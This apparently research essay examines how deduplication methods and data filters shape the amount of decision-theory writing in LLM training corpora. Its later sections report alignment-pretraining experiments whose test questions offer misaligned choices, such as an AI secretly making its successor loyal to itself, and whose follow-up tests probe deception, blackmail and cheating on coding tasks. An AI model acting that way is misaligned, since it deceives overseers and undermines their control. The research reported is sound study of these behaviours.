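*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes 20 groups of 450, but those numbers must be reversed, because 20 groups of 450 would match two pages with 99% overlap only 20% of the time. Penedo and colleagues describe the same setup as 450 groups of 20. If so, RefinedWeb's cutoff is sharper than FineWeb's. RefinedWeb detects 30% of pairs at 70% overlap and over 99% at 80%, while FineWeb detects 56% and 92%.

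The average decision-theory discussion on LessWrong has about 1,850 words in the post and 2,860 in the comments. Suppose the LessWrong and GreaterWrong versions both include all of this and each adds 300 words of menus that the other lacks. Their overlap would be about 89%, and FineWeb's settings would detect them as duplicates more than 99% of the time. If the Alignment Forum's version has only the post, its overlap with LessWrong's would be 39%, and the chance of detecting the pair would be below 1%.

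The table shows how the four methods would treat copies of decision-theory writing. The entries are inferred from how the methods work, since nobody appears to have tested them on these pages.

| Copies | Same address | Same hash | Repeated passage | MinHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unchanged page in two crawls | Removed | Removed | Text cut from one | Removed |
| LessWrong and GreaterWrong versions | Both stay | Both stay | Shared text cut from one | Usually removed |
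| LessWrong and Alignment Forum versions of a much-discussed post | Both stay | Both stay | Shared text cut from one | Both usually stay |
| Preprint and published paper | Both stay | Both stay | Unchanged stretches cut from one | Depends on the revisions |
| The same description of Newcomb's problem in two essays | Both stay | Both stay | Cut from one if long enough | Both stay |

None of these methods reliably finds paraphrased explanations. *CuraWeb* describes an extra stage that looks for them by turning each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. This stage may discard documents that are merely similar. Its developers reduced the errors by requiring evidence from several matches before removing a document, but 28% of matches in the highest band of similarity were still false. The stage could plausibly mistake two essays for duplicates if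 they describe Newcomb's problem in similar ways but argue for opposite choices, although the developers did not test this.

### Duplicate rates in whole corpora

Elazar and colleagues used hashes to count exact copies in their ten corpora. They report the share of documents that have at least one exact copy. Removing duplicates would delete a smaller share, because one document from each set of copies would stay. The last column below gives that smaller share, calculated from their counts.

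| Corpus | Documents with an identical copy | Documents that deduplication would delete |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 66% | 35% |
| RedPajama | 49% | 26% |
| OSCAR, a web corpus | 38% | 34% |
| S2ORC, academic papers | 33% | 17% |
| C4 and peS2o | about 0% | about 0% |

The Pile's rate is high because its builders deliberately repeated the sources they valued, so the LessWrong commenter was only partly right about it.

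A corpus with no exact copies can still contain near-copies. Lee and colleagues found that 3% of C4's documents were near-copies, mostly pages that software had generated from templates, such as flight adverts with different city names. In RealNews, a corpus of news articles, the figure was 14%, partly because some articles had appeared on several sites.

These rates are weak evidence of how often philosophy is duplicated. The most common duplicate in RedPajama is a template for plant names, with 213,922 copies, and in OSCAR it is a notice telling visitors to register before logging in. A corpus could contain many copies of such pages but only one of each paper on causal decision theory.

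### FineWeb's tests

Penedo and colleagues got a better corpus by deduplicating each crawl separately than by deduplicating across all 96. They tried the second method first because they assumed that removing more duplicates would improve the corpus. They applied MinHash across the crawls from newest to oldest, which reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed as much as 90% of the oldest crawls. A model trained on a sample of the remaining text scored little better than one trained without deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and the new model matched the one trained on RefinedWeb.

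To find out why, they trained two models on text from a late 2013 crawl. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived the comparison with other crawls. The other used text that the comparison had removed, which they first deduplicated within that crawl. The removed text produced the better model. The surviving text had more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

The likely explanation is that useful pages tend to stay online. A good page from 2013 also appears in later crawls, so deduplication deletes the 2013 copy. A spam page that soon vanished has no later copy, so it stays. Across the whole corpus, a page found in fifty crawls then counts no more than a page found in one. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing sets of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small sets can do harm.

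Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found more evidence that the number of copies of a page indicates its quality, but training on many of those copies was harmful. They trained models on 138 billion tokens chosen in different ways from DCLM's filtered pages. Choosing pages at random gave an average score of 44.4 on 22 tasks. Removing duplicates first lowered the score to 41.7, because widely copied pages were no longer more likely to be chosen. Keeping one copy of each page that had at least seven duplicates, and nothing else, gave 45.8, although this discarded over 96% of the documents. Keeping whole sets of copies together gave the worst score, 34.1.

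*xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), which describes a small model called xGen, objects to leaving copies in a corpus for this purpose. It argues that doing so lets the number of copies covertly influence what the corpus contains, and can make a new dataset look better on benchmarks than it is. The model's developers record the number of copies and use it as one of several signs of quality.

FineWeb's tests also provide little evidence about the effect of training on many copies of a page. Each model trained on 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, so a page in all 96 crawls would appear about 1.7 times on average in the sample, compared with 96 times in the full corpus.

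Deduplicating each crawl separately left five times as many tokens as deduplicating them together. The separate method therefore increases a page's share of the data if more than about five crawls contain the page, and reduces it if fewer do. This inference from the totals assumes that later filters treat all the copies alike.

### Mirrors and cross-posts

An old LessWrong thread is far more likely to pass that threshold of five crawls than one from the last few months, because more crawls have been run since it was posted. Wikipedia's article on Newcomb's paradox should pass easily, but a philosopher's personal page or a thread on a small forum may not. FineWeb's method therefore probably gives more weight to Wikipedia, the *Stanford Encyclopedia* and LessWrong's older debates, and less to obscure academic and lay pages.

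Anyone could check this with Tang, Ranjan and colleagues' *TxT360* (2024), a corpus deduplicated across 99 web crawls that includes a count of how many copies each page had. Its sample record, a blog post about LG televisions, had 166 copies in 57 crawls. Selecting the pages from lesswrong.com and plato.stanford.edu would give the same kinds of counts for the forum and the encyclopedia, though the record of which crawls held the copies is incomplete.

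Mirror sites should add less duplicate text than repeated crawls do. MinHash will usually match a LessWrong page with its GreaterWrong copy and keep only one. FineWeb's deduplication kept one page at random, so counting only lesswrong.com pages could miss threads kept from GreaterWrong. Short posts are an exception. If a 200-word post has no comments and each site adds 200 words of its own, the two pages overlap by only a third, and both will almost certainly stay.

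Both copies of a cross-post are more likely to survive the removal of duplicates when people discuss the post. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, lets authors publish a post there and on LessWrong at the same time, and each site has its own comments. The two pages are nearly identical if nobody replies, but long discussions on both sites make them fairly different documents, even though they share the same main text.

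The choice of which duplicate to keep also affects how many comments stay in the training data. *Olmo 3* kept the most recent copy from each set of near-duplicates, which for a forum thread is normally the one with the most replies. A random choice would sometimes keep a copy crawled a day after the post appeared, which would usually have fewer replies.

### Preprints and published papers

Deduplication often keeps both the preprint and the journal version of a paper because their wording differs enough. MinHash compares runs of five words, so changing one word breaks up to five runs. If changes are scattered evenly and affect a fraction *p* of the words, a share *u* = (1 − *p*)⁵ of the runs stays intact, and the overlap between the two versions is *u* ÷ (2 − *u*). The table shows the results under FineWeb's settings.

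| Words changed | Overlap | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 97% |
| 1 in 20 | 63% | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 42% | 1% |

A match is easier to detect when the revisions are confined to one part of a paper. Rewriting a fifth of the paper from scratch leaves an overlap of 67% and a 43% chance of detection. Copy-editing alone would rarely change as many as one word in twenty. But a preprint taken from its LaTeX source and a journal version taken from a PDF can also differ in formulas, page headers and references, which lowers the overlap further.

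Builders may never compare the two versions at all. As *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) explains, it is most common to deduplicate each source separately, which leaves any overlap between sources in place. *Olmo 3*, for example, describes no step that compares its academic PDFs with its arXiv files. If *Functional Decision Theory* reached both sources, its expected number of uses would be:

**2.4 as an arXiv paper + 0.83 as a PDF = about 3.2**

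This favours academic papers on arXiv, which include a good deal of rationalist work and little of the older philosophical literature. A paper that exists only as a PDF on its author's website would get just the 0.83 uses. TxT360's builders checked its research papers for duplicates against the web pages and each other, so fewer should remain in that dataset.

### Stock descriptions of Newcomb's problem

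Many people who write about Newcomb's problem copy a standard description of it and then add their own argument. Lee and colleagues observe that people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote the same source. A long passage that appears in two descriptions was therefore probably copied.

MinHash would not detect a short description shared by two otherwise different essays. If two 1,000-word essays share a 100-word description, their overlap is about 5%. Passage matching could find the description if it meets the minimum length. A 60-word description has about 80 tokens, enough for Lee and colleagues' 50-token rule, but only about 360 bytes, too few for Olmo 3, whose developers looked for passages of at least 500 bytes. A 100-word description would be long enough for both.

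Removing repeated descriptions of Newcomb's problem barely reduces a class's total, but it can leave an essay arguing about two boxes that it never describes. The effect should be strongest for lay and rationalist writing, since academics usually describe the problem in their own words or quote it briefly, though this difference is a guess. It is more certain that at least one full description survives, because *Olmo 3* kept one occurrence of every repeated passage.

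### Deliberate repetition

After removing accidental copies, builders often repeat selected documents on purpose. Some base the number of repetitions on the number of copies they found. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents a multilingual successor to FineWeb, TxT360's recipe uses a page three times if it had two to five copies, five times if it had six to 100, eight times if it had 101 to 1,000, and ten times if it had more. The table compares an old thread that 50 crawls each saved once with a page that only one crawl saved.

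| Method | Uses of the old thread | Uses of the other page |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplicating each crawl separately | 50 | 1 |
| Deduplicating all crawls together | 1 | 1 |
| All crawls together, then TxT360's recipe | 5 | 1 |
| All crawls together, then repetition by quality, as in *Olmo 3* | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 |

FineWeb2's builders found that pages with only one copy and pages with the most copies were generally low in quality, so they gave the most repetitions to pages with an intermediate number of copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a similar system for a European Portuguese corpus that limits the weight of very large sets of duplicates. Either approach would help a LessWrong thread with a few dozen copies more than a notice with a million.

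Olmo 3's developers knew that the number of copies was a weak sign of quality, but chose to discard it and rely on their classifier instead. A thread with three mirrors therefore gets no advantage from them. But if the classifier ranks the thread in the top 5% for its topic, it may appear about seven times in the training data, while a lower-ranked philosophy page may be removed. This repetition can reverse the effect of deduplication, and which class of writing gains depends on the classifier.

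Repeated text adds to a class's token count even when the model learns little more from it. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares repeating text with adding the same amount of new text. Repeating mathematical text worked almost as well as adding new mathematical text. Using Wikipedia text twice was only slightly worse than adding new text, but repeating it more heavily was much worse. A model would therefore probably learn more from three different articles about Newcomb's paradox than from one article used three times, as in the Pile.

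## An experiment in removing and adding text about AI

Decision theory supplies a few million tokens in corpora of billions or trillions, which may be too little to affect how a model behaves. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The closest experiment is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which varied the amount of text about AI in a training corpus. Filtering out such text could also change the balance between rationalist and academic writing. Much rationalist decision theory is about AI, so a filter could remove LessWrong's arguments about Newcomb's problem and leave those of academic philosophers.

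Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages that had passed the DCLM filter, then on 50 billion more in a midtraining stage. One model used this text unchanged, and another used it with most of the text about AI removed. Two more used the unchanged text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

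### The blocklist

The researchers removed AI text with a blocklist of 221 terms, excluding every page that contained at least one of them. The terms include science-fiction characters such as HAL 9000, companies such as OpenAI, research groups such as MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer".

The software removes other pages only if they contain a term from each of two lists. The first list has 128 names for an intelligent entity, such as "AI", "robot" or "autonomous system". The second has 336 mostly negative terms, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction", but also includes "goals" and "consciousness". The software searches the whole page, so the two terms can be thousands of words apart.

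Tice and colleagues accepted many false positives so that their list would miss very little. They labelled 529 documents, drawn mainly from DCLM, LessWrong and a collection of AI safety literature. They wanted the list to catch all 230 that discussed misaligned AI or showed other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the main data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents.

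### Which decision theory it would catch

The paper prints only a few examples from each list, so working out which texts on decision theory the blocklist would remove takes some guesswork. It would remove the LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, because "LLM" is enough. It might also remove *VDT*, another LessWrong post, which opens by describing "a superintelligent predictor, Omega". Tice and colleagues added "Superintelligence" to their list, but the paper does not show whether the pattern also matches "superintelligent".

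Comments make a page more likely to be removed. *Counterfactual Mugging*, for example, has roughly 32,000 words of comments. A LessWrong discussion that long almost certainly mentions AI and includes a word like "dangerous". If the comments survived text extraction, the whole page would be removed.

A journal abstract contains less text that could match the filter. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein) opens by arguing that evidential decision theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. The opening mentions no AI system, company or robot, so a similar abstract would pass.

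The filter may remove longer academic texts too. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) states Newcomb's problem in terms of what "the agent" will get, as academics often do. One of the 20 most common triggers in the experiment was a pair labelled "Agents & Risk". If the word "agent" counts as an intelligent entity, the filter would remove any paper that also contains "goals" or "kills". Philosophers' examples often contain such words. For instance, one well-known objection to causal decision theory involves a button that kills all psychopaths. But the label may refer to narrower terms, such as "AI agent" and "existential risk", in which case the filter would keep most of these papers.

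The filter would keep or remove a casual discussion of Newcomb's problem depending on how the poster tells the story. A hypothetical Reddit thread in which a psychic fills the boxes would contain none of the filter's terms, so it would stay. If the poster made the predictor an AI and one reply called it evil, the filter would remove the page.

The filter therefore probably removes most of LessWrong's decision theory, much less of the lay writing, and an uncertain share of the academic writing. It should keep most abstracts but might remove long entries in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*. Tice and colleagues consider the blocklist too crude for commercial training runs. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, they wrote that they did not expect to recommend filtering out AI text at all.

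The experiment involved very little decision theory. By the earlier estimate, about 1 million tokens of LessWrong's writing on decision theory would pass the DCLM filter. The experiment used about 13% of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens, so it would have included about 130,000 of the LessWrong tokens. The blocklist removed 46.5 billion tokens from the main data, about 360,000 times as many. Any effect on the model must have come almost entirely from other text.

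### How the models' choices changed

Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Of the questions, 2,671 were based on articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. They generated synthetic documents only for the first group, so they could use the textbook questions to test whether the effect spread to other questions.

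They then gave all the models the same further training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model, when told that it was an AI, chose the misaligned option before and after this training.

| Training text | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
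| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions and mostly survived further training. The gap remained when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the article questions, the figures were then 9% with these documents and 34% with the unchanged text.

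The results for removing AI text and adding text about misaligned AI are harder to interpret. A model that guesses will choose the misaligned option 50% of the time, close to the scores of 45% and 51%. The model trained on unchanged text was the most likely to choose an option by its position. Because the researchers averaged scores over both orders of the options, that habit pushes a score towards 50%. Some of the fall from 45% to 31% could therefore reflect more attention to the content of the options rather than a change in attitude. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

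After further training, the model trained on added text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, adding arguments for a view to a corpus would not necessarily make the finished model hold that view.

The timing of the added text also mattered. The researchers tried adding 500 million tokens about misaligned AI (about 0.09% of all the training text) only at the end, in an extra stage of a billion tokens, yet misaligned choices rose to 73.5% on the article questions and 68% on the textbook questions, well above chance. After further training, the model still made misaligned choices on 47.5% of the article questions, compared with 41% for the model trained on the unchanged text.

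A token can therefore have more influence late in training than early. In midtraining, the Allen Institute used Stack Exchange answers and also questions made from Reddit posts, and these may have more effect than their share of all training tokens suggests. Most LessWrong threads and philosophy papers presumably appear in the main stage, among trillions of other tokens.

### How small a share can matter

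One percent is a small share of a corpus but a very large amount of text on one subject. In the main stage it came to 5 billion tokens, about 1,100 times as many as all the decision theory on LessWrong:

**5 billion ÷ 4.5 million = about 1,100**

It also comes to about 1.9 million tokens per article question, about three times as many as LessWrong has under its Newcomb's problem tag.

The documents also closely matched the questions. Each showed an AI in a similar situation making one of the two choices and explained why it had avoided the other. Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less. The researchers suspect that too much of the text was plot and scenery, or that the models could not apply the lesson to high-stakes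 decisions. LessWrong's arguments about Newcomb's problem are more direct than these stories, but its long comment threads contain many digressions.

Much smaller sets of documents can have an effect if they are focused and come late in training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used synthetic documents to encourage compassion for animals. Their model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a similar model trained on instructions and answers. *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* gives the number of documents as 2,500. If they averaged about 740 tokens, like those of Tice and colleagues, they totaled about 1.9 million tokens, fewer than LessWrong has on decision theory.

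The effect may not spread far beyond the subject of the documents. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* trained a model on synthetic documents supporting the claim that AIs are moral persons. The model's answers to some questions about the moral importance of AIs changed significantly, but in other contexts it behaved much as before.

### OpenAI's follow-up

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested the documents of Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one version on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, one on the same amount about misaligned AI, and one on neither. All three then had training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. None had safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

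On the original questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the model trained on text about aligned AI scoring highest and the one trained on text about misaligned AI scoring lowest. The gaps were smaller than in the earlier experiment, especially on the textbook questions.

The pattern disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations designed to elicit deception, blackmail or other bad behaviour, neither set of documents consistently led to better behaviour, and both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI scored higher than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

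OpenAI calls these results preliminary. It suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that adding the text earlier might have a more lasting effect. Still, in both experiments, training text had its clearest effect on questions that closely resembled it. By analogy, training on LessWrong posts might change whether a model takes one box or both in Newcomb's problem without changing how it negotiates with another AI system.

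### Measuring answers to decision problems

Researchers already use DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety group Redwood Research, to measure how models answer Newcomb-like problems. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of its 537 multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI, 407 have correct answers and test understanding, while the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly. A leading model's attitudes are therefore unlikely to result from misunderstanding the theories.

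Other tests use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal decision theory recommends defecting against a copy of oneself, while evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, but GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. All nine presumably trained on much of the same public web text, so differences in later training may explain some of the variation.

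*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives direct evidence that later training can change a model's view of decision theory without any new text about it. The researchers used reinforcement learning on games between copies of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. They scored each answer by how many points it would win on average against other answers from the same model. Under this rule, answers that defect never score below the group's average and answers that cooperate never score above it, so training rewarded defection.

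Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from the evidential to the causal view and two switched the other way. A model's answers therefore don't reliably show the balance of its training text.

In the same experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. This is better evidence about their training data than a choice of one box, because the models must have learned about functional decision theory from text that discusses it. That text could still be a small amount of writing from LessWrong, or papers and summaries published elsewhere.

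Training can also teach a general procedure for making decisions. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Microsoft researchers trained models to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The skill often carried over to unfamiliar subjects and wordings. But this result does not show whether web text could move a model between causal and evidential decision theory, because causal and evidential theorists both maximise expected utility and disagree about which probabilities to use.

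### An experiment with decision-theory text

A direct test would start with copies of one open model, such as Olmo 3. Researchers can search Olmo 3's training text for the decision theory already in it. Each copy would train on the same extra billion tokens, except for the part shown below.

| Text added | What it would test |
|---|---|
| LessWrong posts and comments on decision theory | The effect of rationalist writing |
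| Academic papers on decision theory | The effect of academic writing |
| Both kinds, rewritten to favour the opposite choice | Whether the conclusion matters more than the style |
| Philosophy on other subjects | Whether any extra philosophy has the same effect |

Each copy of the model should receive the same number of tokens, and one copy should receive only ordinary web text. Researchers could start with 4.5 million tokens, about what LessWrong has, then try 45 million and 450 million. They would have to repeat or paraphrase text to reach the larger amounts. If only the largest amount had an effect, the amount already on the web would probably be too small to matter on its own, at least at that stage of training.

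Removing decision theory requires a separate test, because a model cannot easily unlearn text it was trained on. Researchers would have to train a new model from the beginning and choose which pages to remove by subject, since an AI blocklist removes far too much other text. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training a complete 6.9-billion-parameter model at about $35,000. At the same cost per token, adding a billion tokens to an existing model's training would cost under $100, so a team could afford to repeat that test many times.

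Researchers could use DTBench for the main measurements, before and after further training. A small model would first have to score clearly above the 40% expected from guessing on the questions with correct answers. Researchers could also check, as Anthropic does for beliefs implanted through synthetic documents, whether the model applies the belief in related tasks and whether it keeps the belief when another model argues against it.

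The 130 attitude questions would detect only fairly large changes. If two models each chose the evidential answer about half the time, a difference of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models' answers question by question and training several copies of each version would make smaller effects easier to find.
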